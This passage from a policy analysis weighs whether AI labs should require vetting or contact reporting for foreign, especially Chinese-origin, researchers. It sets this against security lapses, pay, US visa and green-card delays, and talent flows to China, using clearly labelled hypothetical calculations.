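The idea has some official support. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The help it listed included "assisting with personnel vetting".

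Khawam and Schnabel want labs to adopt technology control plans, the written procedures that defense contractors and chipmakers already use to decide which employees may see controlled technology. A lab would need to adapt them, because an internal model can produce controlled information on demand. Other industries log who opened which stored files, but Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI labs instead log what staff ask a model and what it answers. Checks on staff would become stricter as access increased:

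| Access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Legal status and government watch lists |
| Staff who query unreleased models or run tests for weapons or hacking abilities | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries, as under section 126.18 |
| The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, covering foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability |

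Most of a company's employees, counting lawyers and salespeople, would face only the lightest check. But researchers at a frontier lab presumably query unreleased models as a normal part of their work, so many of the people the labs fear losing would have their foreign contacts reviewed.

The proposal would also let "contacts and conduct" determine who gets access. These are very different tests, since hiding an approach from a foreign official counts as conduct, while simply having a mother in Wuhan counts as a contact. Vetting based only on conduct would be similar to an approach-based rule, but a review of continuing contacts resembles a nationality-based rule administered by an investigator.

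Vetting would do least to protect Chinese citizens from exclusion. Existing license exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology, but no comparable exception covers China. The official policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals to access defense-related technical data. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to exclude some staff from certain weapons-related tests, so even a Chinese researcher with a clean record could still be barred from part of the work.

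Better vetting also probably would not have prevented the June order, because the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards. At most, a recognized vetting system might have given officials a reason to exempt Anthropic's staff from the order, while customers still lost access.

Government help with vetting could create a new problem of trust. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said in Senate testimony that California's disclosure rules for outside investigations of candidates hinder counterintelligence checks, and he argued that a company shouldn't have to share such an assessment with the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. That would solve a legal problem for the lab, but a researcher could lose access because of a file that neither she nor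 her manager had seen.

Anthropic's staff would have particular reason to hesitate. The Pentagon, one of the agencies told to offer help, has raised concerns in court about the company's reliance on people with ties to China. In October, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reports. The government's help in running a vetting system won't in itself reassure researchers who fear the government more than their employer.

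Vetting would still be better for most foreign researchers than a general ban, and the events of June made a ban look more plausible. But this argument is weaker as a defense of a contact-reporting duty, because a lab would first have to show that officials would accept the duty instead of a ban. No official is known to have promised that.

### The arrest at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a recorder in an executive conference room, plugged into the back of a television and hidden with toilet paper. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Prosecutors charged him with secretly recording conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, but not with espionage.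 When the FBI announced the arrest, neither it nor OpenAI had found evidence of a leak.

No trial or conviction had been reported by early November, when AsiaOne published details from a court filing. According to the filing, he was in contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him, and he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

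The arrest revived a wider argument about foreign staff, and a Washington Post story described fears that American technology companies were hiring spies. But no lab has publicly restricted foreign researchers in response, and no researcher has publicly cited the case or the debate as a reason for leaving. The arrest became public less than two months ago, so some people could still be looking for other jobs.

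Alfozan's record shows the limits of background checks. He had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had worked at Meta for five years, a fairly ordinary career for a Silicon Valley engineer. The evidence against him came mostly from physical security and computer records. A sweep found the recorder, and on October 5 a camera filmed him looking for it behind the television. Forlini treats his return to the room as a further lapse. OpenAI said it restricted his access to parts of the office sometime between September 30 and October 9, but it isn't clear whether this was before or after October 5.

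DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls can apply to all employees, regardless of citizenship.

### The growth of insider-risk teams

AI labs have also been hiring people to deal with insider risk, the danger that employees steal or leak secrets, or that outsiders manipulate them into doing so. Such hiring grew at Anthropic and also at OpenAI, where the number of hires rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026, according to figures from the data firm Revelio Labs cited by the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

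Insider-risk jobs have also become more like government work. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. In 2026 it sought a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. Constantin reports that its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. People with this background know how foreign intelligence services recruit, but a Chinese-origin researcher who remembers the FBI's role in the China Initiative may find it hard to confide in them.

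Anthropic's advertisement for an insider-risk investigator puts "our people" ahead of data and infrastructure. The investigator finds out whether outsiders are targeting employees and, where necessary, conducts sensitive interviews with staff. This kind of investigator would receive reports under a contact-reporting duty. Software can flag an unusual download, but it is much less likely to detect that an employee's new friend from a conference has started asking odd questions. O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence agent quoted by Huxiu, said that espionage recruitment starts with conferences, business introductions, drinks or dating apps, never with a polite request for secrets.

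Some security executives recommend much more than a reporting duty. Evanoff, chief security officer of the security company Verkada, recommends that companies whose work affects national security examine candidates' social connections, finances and social media, use lie detectors if necessary, and keep checking employees' finances after they join. No frontier lab is known to use lie detectors. If one introduced them together with a reporting duty, the experience of the nuclear laboratories suggests that staff would object mainly to the lie detectors.

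Another case at OpenAI came closer to policing personal contacts. On October 1, the company fired three safety researchers after an investigation into leaks. According to Huxiu, security staff had looked through their personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. All three denied leaking, and they wrote in an open letter that the sudden firings were destroying the openness OpenAI had once valued. The company replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

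The firings concerned suspected leaks, and nothing in the account suggests that nationality was involved. But they showed OpenAI staff that private conversations with outsiders could become part of an investigation. A written reporting duty might help, because staff would know in advance which contacts matter. It might also make things worse if the company treated every unreported conversation as grounds for dismissal.

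### The case for fixing basic security first

Opponents of measures based on origin can argue that these measures drive away talent while spies still have easier ways in. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. After the arrest, former OpenAI employees told reporters they weren't surprised. Five people familiar with the company's practices said staff had warned its leaders for years, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size once gave some protection, but AI agents can now search it.

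Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes much of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls and that its main repository doesn't contain the model weights. One person told the reporters that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, before the bugging case.

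Cathedral, a security company taking part in Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities, targeted the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, pay and job offers, and messages about the most advanced models, Huxiu reports. Anthropic said that the breach affected a limited number of systems and did not reach model weights or code. A foreign government that could do the same could learn a good deal about the company without befriending a researcher.

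The claim about talent has less evidence behind it. Industry observers cited by The State of AI predicted that strict controls could push people toward places with lighter rules, such as Europe, but nobody has documented such a move from the frontier labs. The clearest individual case is Yao's, and he went to another lab owned by an American company.

Better security can't entirely replace contact reporting, because someone can always pressure a researcher to reveal a technique she knows. But basic security affects how many people a reporting duty has to cover. As long as most engineers can read most of the code, a duty tied to sensitive access would apply to nearly all of them. If the lab first limits access to each project to the people working on it, the same duty could cover a much smaller group. According to Constantin, Meta's superintelligence lab is in a building that other staff can't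 enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such a rule burdens staff equally, wherever they are from.

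## How a reporting duty compares with pay and visas

For most researchers at frontier labs, a contact-reporting duty matters much less than pay and whether they can stay in the country. It could still change where some of them work, because many have rival offers about as good as their current job. Whether the effect is large enough to notice beside pay and visas (Premise 4) therefore depends on how closely researchers' other offers match their current jobs, as well as on how much they dislike the duty.

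### A simple model of the choice

In economics, a compensating differential is the extra pay someone needs to accept a condition they dislike. Suppose Mei, the hypothetical researcher from Shanghai who must file 31 reports in her first year under a nationality-based rule, would accept the rule for an extra $50,000 a year. That sum is her compensating differential, and it measures her dislike of the rule in the same unit as her salary.

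With everything in dollars, the yearly value of a job to her is a sum:

value = pay + research opportunity + immigration security + treatment at work

Research opportunity includes computing power and good colleagues. Immigration security is how sure Mei can be of staying in the country, and treatment at work includes the reporting duty. She stays in her current job unless another is better for her by enough to at least make up for the trouble of moving.

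The duty makes her job worth $50,000 less to her, so she leaves only if the job was ahead of her best alternative by less than that. If it was ahead by $300,000, she stays. The $50,000 should therefore be compared with the gap between her job and the next-best one rather than with a salary of over a million, because that gap can be small even when both salaries are huge.

Scientists trade money for working conditions. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers, and found that firms that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. No one is known to have estimated the salary value of a reporting duty this way. An economist could do so without much difficulty by showing a few hundred AI researchers pairs of invented job offers with different salaries and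 reporting rules, and inferring from their choices how much extra pay they would want in return for accepting each rule.

### What the labs pay

Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff now cost the company more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. This average covers all staff and presumably includes shares, so it isn't a researcher's salary, but researchers probably get more than the average.

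OpenAI's British accounts also show high pay. The company's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). The average was £1.1 million the year before, and about two-thirds of the 2025 total came as shares, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian story. The largest packages went to AI researchers. Employees usually have to stay for several years to receive all of their shares, so some people who resent a new rule may leave only when their shares come through.

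In July 2025 Meta was said to be offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. These offers are the most famous and the most disputed, and sums that large concern very few people. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese essay on AI pay, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder both said Meta was making such offers. According to the essay, a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

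Pay in China has risen quickly but is still much lower for ordinary researchers. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report based on interviews with headhunters and staff, puts a typical model researcher's pay at 2 to 3 million yuan a year, or roughly $300,000 to $450,000. One algorithm engineer said the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept had doubled in a year. Each large company has perhaps 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), and a few earning more than 100 million. A star can therefore do well in either country, but an ordinary researcher who returned to China would probably take a large pay cut.

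High pay doesn't seem to keep people for long. 宁明亮Seerning cites counts from the tracker People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Data from Zeki seem to conflict with this, showing three hires for every departure at Meta in 2025, though the trackers may cover different months and kinds of job. In the People in AI counts, Anthropic's researchers have been at the company for a median of only 0.8 years, mostly because the research staff grew by about 150% in a year, which means at least 60% of them must have joined in that time.

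### What immigration rules cost

Labs mostly rely on a few visa routes. A foreign student who finishes a technical degree at an American university can usually work for up to three years on student status. The H-1B is the usual next step, but the government issues only 85,000 new ones a year to companies and chooses among applicants by lottery. The O-1, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit, and researchers with a strong publication record often qualify. Permanent residence, or a green card, is the step after these visas.

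In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers hired outside the United States, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). Twenty states sued, and on June 8, 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin voided the policy nationwide, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorized and that the administration had skipped the required rulemaking. The White House defended the president's authority and pointed to a similar order that had survived in court, IANS's *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) reported.

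An appeals court refused on July 24 to suspend Sorokin's ruling on the $100,000 H-1B visa fee (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*), but Trump extended the fee order in September (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The government also introduced further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners that month (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

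In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee that might replace the first one. It would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit, including those for graduates with advanced American degrees. No final rule is known to have followed. The new fee would apply to a petition for a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford, while the first fee did not because she was already in the country. The new fee shouldn't affect most moves between labs, because someone who already holds an H-1B through a company normally doesn't count toward the limit again.

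The proposed H-1B fee is trivial for a frontier lab. It is about what Anthropic spends on one average employee in a month. Paying it for all 219 of the company's H-1B approvals since fiscal year 2021 would have cost about $22.6 million, which is what Anthropic now spends on 19 employees in a year. The lottery is a bigger obstacle because a lab can't pay to win it.

Waiting for permanent residence is worse, at least for people born in China or India. The government limits how many green cards go to people born in any one country, so a Canadian citizen born in Beijing waits in the Chinese line. An applicant's place in line depends on their priority date, roughly the day their application process began. Each month the State Department publishes cutoff dates that determine who may proceed. The table shows how far back the cutoff dates were on November 1, 2026, calculated from NoticeWatch's *Visa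 Bulletin priority dates and chart determination*. EB-1 is for outstanding researchers and people of extraordinary ability, and EB-2 is mainly for people with advanced degrees.

| Category and step | Born in China | Born in India | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, filing the final application | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 4 months | No wait |
| EB-1, receiving the green card | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 9 months | No wait |
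| EB-2, filing the final application | 3 years 10 months | 11 years 9 months | 7 months |
| EB-2, receiving the green card | 5 years 1 month | 13 years | 1 year 7 months |

These are the waits of people now reaching the front of the line, and someone who joins today could wait longer. The line barely moved for December, according to The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026), and Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) lists the same cutoff dates for India as in November.

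Green card cutoff dates can also move backward. India's EB-1 cutoff moved from April 2023 to October 2022 over two months this summer. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases August 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reported that no EB-2 green cards were available to Indians in August, and that the State Department had warned of similar problems in the EB-1 category for India and the EB-2 category for China.

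Filing the final application makes a researcher more secure, because she can then apply for a work permit that doesn't depend on her H-1B and, after 180 days, can usually change employers without starting again. But the government decides each month whether applicants may use the earlier filing dates. It allowed this in October and November 2026 but not in August or September, so two colleagues with nearly the same priority date can end up in quite different positions.

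Green card waits probably push some people out of the country and keep others in it because they don't want to lose the years they have already waited. This makes the effect of a reporting duty harder to measure, since some researchers who would leave because of the duty may be waiting for their green cards first.

### What AI researchers have said about their reasons

The best survey of AI researchers on this subject predates the pandemic, so it is too old to be a guide to late 2026. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports on 524 researchers surveyed in 2019 who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where they would move, followed by lifestyle and culture, then the political climate and personal relationships. Just under half said a country's immigration policies were important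 to them, and about a quarter said immigration difficulties were putting them off a country.

That order fits the view that the work comes first. But the survey's questions were about countries, and a reporting duty mainly affects a choice between employers, who may offer much the same work in the same city. None of the questions covered security rules, so a researcher who felt under suspicion might have ticked "political climate" or ticked nothing.

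No known survey since 2025 has asked AI researchers in particular these questions. The *Nature* poll of researchers considering leaving the United States covered all sciences. More recent accounts of why America has become less attractive tend to list causes without weighing them. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, which summarizes a New York Times story, for example, names funding cuts, stricter immigration policies and suspicion of foreign scientists. Their effects would be hard to separate, since the same people face all three.

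### An invented calculation of departures

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 350 are of Chinese origin. That share is the low end of the 35% to 42% estimated from conference data. The other numbers in this example are invented.

If a reporting duty raises the yearly departure rate among the 350 by one percentage point, the lab loses another 3.5 people a year. If it raises the rate by three points, the lab loses another 10.5. For comparison, suppose that 150 of the 350 are on temporary visas, and that 4% to 10% of them leave each year because they can't renew their status or are tired of waiting for a green card. The lab would then lose 6 to 15 people a year for those reasons.

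| Cause | Assumption | Chinese-origin researchers lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Departure rate rises by 1 point | 3.5 |
| Reporting duty | Departure rate rises by 3 points | 10.5 |
| Visas | 4% of 150 visa holders go | 6 |
| Visas | 10% of 150 visa holders go | 15 |

On these numbers, the lab loses more people to visa problems than to the duty in most combinations, but it loses more to a harsh duty than to a mild visa problem. The loss from the duty depends mostly on how much it raises the departure rate. Going from one added point to three triples the loss, while changing the Chinese-origin share from 35% to 42% raises the larger loss only from 10.5 to 12.6 people a year. Both ends of the one-to-three-point range are arbitrary. A duty that almost nobody minds might add a tenth of a point, or one person every three years. The closest measured figure, the extra four in 100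 ethnically Chinese graduates who left the United States, reflects a single decision about which country to work in.

A lab could lose researchers to a reporting duty for several years without detecting the effect, especially if it is growing fast. Suppose that 10% of its Chinese-origin researchers, or 35 people, leave in a normal year. That number would typically vary by five or six from year to year by chance alone. An extra 3.5 departures would be hard to distinguish from this variation. An extra 10.5 would be somewhat noticeable, but a manager could easily attribute them to a rival's hiring. Over five years, the three-point case adds up to more than 50 extra departures.

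The loss includes declined offers as well as departures. If the same lab makes 100 offers a year to Chinese-origin candidates and the duty cuts acceptances from 60 to 55, the lab loses five more people a year. Those five may be harder to replace than they once were, because arrivals from abroad are already falling.

### The case that the duty is negligible

The burden of the duty is tiny compared with the pay. Mei earns $1.2 million a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $600 an hour, so the eight hours she spends on forms in the first year are worth $4,800, about 0.4% of her pay. The research on workplace monitoring also found only small average effects on satisfaction and stress.

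Researchers at frontier labs have already accepted that they can't publish their best work, a condition many scientists dislike more than filling out forms. Stern's finding suggests that scientists will accept lower pay to be able to publish, and the labs have evidently paid enough to make up for losing that. If money can make up for giving up a public scientific career, it can probably make up for filing a few reports about old classmates.

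A lab could pay researchers for the inconvenience. American law forbids employers to pay people differently because of their national origin, so the lab would have to give the raise to all 1,000 researchers, not only the 350 of Chinese origin. At $50,000 each, that would cost $50 million a year, or about 4% of a research payroll of $1.2 billion. Paying only the 350 would cost $17.5 million. A rich lab could afford the full raise. It could also switch to an approach-based rule, which would require no extra pay.

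I think this argument is right about the average researcher with no particular fear of the government and no equally good offer elsewhere, but it is weaker for researchers who have either.

### When rivals match each other's pay

If two labs both pay big salaries, pay matters less to a researcher choosing between them, and in the model it cancels out. If the research is also similar, the choice can depend on how they would be treated at work.

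Suppose the advantage of each researcher's job over the best alternative is spread evenly between zero and $1 million a year, and each of them dislikes the duty as much as Mei does, equivalent to a $50,000 loss. The duty would then lead 5% of them to leave, or about 18 of the 350. If rivals matched each other's offers so closely that the advantage was spread between zero and $200,000, five times as many would leave, which is 25%, or about 88 people. These would be one-time losses, and both figures are too high for a real lab, since many Chinese-origin researchers have few contacts to report or wouldn't mind reporting them.

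Some evidence suggests that choices between labs are this close. Yao Shunyu moved to similar work at Google DeepMind partly because of Anthropic's statements about China. Meta's experience also suggests that the largest offers don't always determine where researchers work, although the People in AI counts don't record why people left.

This argument has two limits. A lab can make a counteroffer, which works if the researcher admits what is bothering them. The duty also only pushes people toward labs that don't have one. If every frontier lab had the same rule, neither pay nor treatment would favor one over another, and for most people the best job without the rule would be far worse.

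### When a visa makes the duty worse

The model adds up pay, research, immigration security and treatment at work as if they were separate, but they are linked for a researcher on a visa. A report to the lab's security office might reach the government, which decides whether the researcher can stay. The duty therefore reduces immigration security as well as worsening treatment at work.

Wei, another invented researcher, is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B who has the same contacts as Mei. He would earn $1.2 million a year in California and $400,000 in China, so losing his status would cost him $4 million over five years. If he thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a report will lead to this, the duty has an expected cost to him of $40,000 a year, not counting the time he spends on reports. Mei, as a US citizen, has much less to fear, so a lab that asked only its naturalized staff about the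 rule would badly underestimate how much it bothers people like Wei.

His fear has some basis. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. The party has about 100 million members, so an honest list of relatives and classmates could well include a few. Anthropic has warned investors that the government might target its staff's visas. Even without government action, being fired over a missed report would be worse for Wei than for Mei, because an H-1B holder who loses a job usually has only 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

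Still, the 1% figure is made up, and nobody at an AI lab is known to have lost a visa because of a report of this kind. Reporting may also make Wei safer, because if investigators find out about a contact some other way, a dated report is good evidence that he wasn't hiding it. And if he lost his US immigration status, he might still keep his job. OpenAI's largest research center outside the United States is in London, according to IT之家, and a lab with an office like that could move him there on similar pay.

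Because visas and reporting duties interact, labs have a fairly cheap remedy, which is to make their foreign staff more secure. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, published in April 2025 by the American technology think tank ITIF, argued for better security measures that don't alienate Chinese researchers, and for a special H-1B category or a faster green card for AI researchers. Only the government can make those immigration changes, but a lab can start the green-card process in an employee's first week instead of waiting a year or two, which puts the employee that much further ahead in line. It can also pay for a lawyer who works for the employee and not for the company, so the employee has someone to ask before filing a first report.

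## Whether researchers who leave would join competitors abroad

If a single American lab adopts a contact-reporting duty, most researchers who leave because of it will probably join another American lab. That could badly hurt the first lab but do little harm to the United States. China would stand to gain more if every frontier lab adopted the duty at once, because researchers could no longer avoid it by changing labs. Premise 5, that those who leave strengthen competitors abroad, is therefore much weaker for a duty at one lab than for an industry-wide one.

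### Where a researcher could go

A rival American lab is the easiest place for a departing researcher to go. Yao Shunyu started at Google DeepMind ten days after resigning from Anthropic, and California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. The former employer loses someone who knows its unpublished methods to a direct rival, but the country keeps both the person and the knowledge. Security suffers slightly, because the researchers who most dislike reporting their contacts would gather at labs that don't require it. Nearly all of them would have innocent reasons, but someone with a contact to hide would also choose those labs.

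If a researcher leaves for a third country, the former employer loses just as much, but the effect on the United States depends on who owns the new lab. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and OpenAI has a large research center there, so a researcher can move to Britain and still work for an American company. A researcher who joined a state-backed venture in the Gulf would no longer be working for one.

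Critics worry most that researchers who leave will join labs in China, because the United States would then lose them to its main competitor. The former employer would also have less protection than it would against a domestic rival, since an American court can order a company in San Francisco to stop using a stolen technique but has little power over one in Beijing.

Most Chinese-origin researchers who leave the United States seem to go to China. Of the 13 people in the 2019 conference sample who had left American institutions by 2025, ten went to China and three elsewhere. At that rate, a lab with 350 Chinese-origin researchers would lose about six a year to China even without a reporting duty. But Sheehan and Zhuang found that many of the 87 who stayed had moved from American universities to companies, so changing employers within the country is evidently common. No known study tracks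 where researchers of different origins go after leaving a frontier lab.

### One lab or all of them

Suppose five American frontier labs of equal size each employ 20 Chinese-origin researchers who would leave over a nationality-based rule if they could get an equally good job elsewhere. If one lab adopts the rule, 17 of its 20 join the other four labs. One takes other work in the United States, one goes to a third country and one goes to China.

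If all five labs adopt it, those 17 can no longer avoid the rule by changing labs. Suppose 13 stay, two take other work in the United States, such as a university post, one goes to China and one to a third country. The other three leave as before. All these numbers are invented.

| Outcome | One lab adopts the rule | All five adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures per adopting lab | 20 | 7 |
| Departures in total | 20 | 35 |
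| To another American frontier lab | 17 | 0 |
| To other work in the United States | 1 | 15 |
| To a third country | 1 | 10 |
| To China | 1 | 10 |

When all five labs have the rule, each loses far fewer people than a lab that has it alone, but ten researchers in total go to China instead of one. Four of the nine extra moves to China occur because five labs have the rule instead of one. The other five occur because researchers can no longer avoid the rule by moving to a domestic rival, which doubles the number each lab loses to China. Different assumptions would change these numbers, but removing that option will send more people abroad unless everyone who would have moved to a rival either stays put or finds other work in the country.

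A lab and the government could therefore want different things. A lab worried about losing staff would rather not be the first to impose a reporting duty, and would prefer that its rivals be bound by one too. The government might prefer that only some labs have the duty if it is worried about losing researchers to China, because researchers who dislike one lab's rule could still work at another American company. However, a foreign intelligence service could then concentrate on the labs without a duty.

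Joint adoption would be hard to arrange privately, because an agreement among competitors about working conditions could draw antitrust scrutiny. A government requirement would avoid that problem, but researchers might still be able to escape the duty by changing jobs within the United States. Three of the 87 researchers who stayed in the country founded companies there, and if the requirement covered only the largest labs, startups could hire people who objected to it. This would matter less under an approach-based rule, because few people would want to leave.

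### What the 30-to-1 ratio compares

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of an October 2026 New York Times story, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. It also describes how China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants over the past two years. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) words the ratio more loosely, as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. A reader could easily conclude that almost nobody moves from the United States to China and that Chinese researchers hardly ever go home.

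The Carnegie Endowment study's 30-to-1 ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with American-origin researchers working in China, with origin based on the first degree. It doesn't count Chinese researchers who go home. If a Tsinghua graduate left OpenAI for ByteDance, she would drop out of the first group without entering the second. Like the study's figures for net gains and losses, the ratio reflects moves over whole careers, not just those made in 2025.

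The ratio is also lopsided partly because the sample has more than four times as many Chinese-origin authors as American-origin ones. If the two groups were the same size and each moved at its current rate, the ratio would be about 7 to 1. The few "Americans" in China may include Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned.

The ratio does support the narrower point that China attracts few researchers from the United States who have no earlier connection to it. An Indian or Canadian researcher who resented a reporting duty would be unlikely to move to Beijing, so Premise 5 is mainly about Chinese-origin staff. Some foreigners do go to China early in their careers. An article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, quotes a Tunisian doctoral student in Shanghai who was impressed by how fast laboratories get built there. According to the article, no official database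 counts the foreign or returning scientists who move to China.

The conference data may also be slow to show change. IANS points out that many researchers in the study chose to study or work in America years ago, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

### Who works at DeepSeek

Another way to look for returnees is to trace where a leading Chinese lab's staff came from. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) did this for DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* covers all 356 people credited as authors on the company's seven main papers. Johnston and Zegart found past affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

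Eighty authors, about 30% of those with known histories, had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. They averaged 4,108 citations, the most of any group in the study, although a few heavily cited authors can raise an average a lot. Most of the 80 are now in China, as are 70.3% of all the authors who had moved between countries.

Johnston and Zegart's 70.3% comes from a sample of people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom naturally live in China. The sample would miss someone who left Tsinghua for Stanford and stayed at Google, so the figure does not show what share of Chinese researchers go home. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people working in America and found that 10% were in China six years later. The two results are compatible, but only the second can serve as a rough rate of return.

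Johnston and Zegart also found that how long authors had spent in the United States didn't predict whether they returned. This is weak evidence against the idea that established researchers are the least likely to leave, because only 13 authors had spent five years or more there and the sample again leaves out nearly everyone who settled in America.

The study is more useful for judging how much China needs returnees. DeepSeek built some of the world's best-known models with a team in which over half of the members with known histories had never studied or worked abroad. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers belong to that group. One more returning researcher would probably add less to such a company than to one short of trained staff. But the large number of highly cited authors with American experience suggests that returnees still contribute a good deal, and someone arriving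 from OpenAI or Anthropic could bring unpublished methods.

### What Chinese companies offer

Chinese companies can offer returning researchers senior posts as well as money. In 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, to lead research on its AI models. Tencent made 姚顺雨, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. He and Yao Shunyu are different people whose names are spelled the same in English. Of the ten returnees in the 2019 sample, two founded companies, two became leaders at large AI-focused technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

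Researchers driven out by a reporting duty may not do as well as other returnees to China. Many researchers return because someone has offered them a laboratory or a company to run, and these returnees are likely to hold unusually senior jobs. A researcher who left in frustration might take an ordinary post, at the much lower pay that ordinary researchers earn in China.

Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, said both push and pull factors had increased the number of researchers working in China, according to The News International. He called the industry that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built "formidable". Researchers with parents in China can now live near them without giving up work on advanced models.

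However, China has restricted founders' access to American money. In April 2026, Chinese agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American investment without clearance, as The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports. China also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Someone who returns to start a company now has fewer possible investors and can't count on selling it to an American buyer.

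### China's travel controls

China also places much heavier restrictions on some AI researchers than any contact-reporting duty would. In March 2025 officials, fearing leaks and poaching, advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Staff at DeepSeek reportedly began handing over their passports around the same time. The Next Web reports that employers justified this by saying the work could expose staff to state or commercial secrets.

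By May 2026 the controls had spread to other private companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that selected people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and no public list shows who is covered. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of that story, says that this is not a complete travel ban and that the rule may not apply to every restricted employee's family.

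Other rules are public. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders. A regulation on leaving and entering China followed on September 15. It lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers the country's industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026).

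The same regulation applies to Chinese citizens who live abroad. Human Rights in China's weekly brief (2026) highlights Article 4, under which someone who breaks the law overseas in a way that endangers "national security and interests" can be barred from leaving China for six months to three years, starting on the day they return. Central government departments can impose the ban, and so can a provincial government once an embassy or consulate has verified the conduct.

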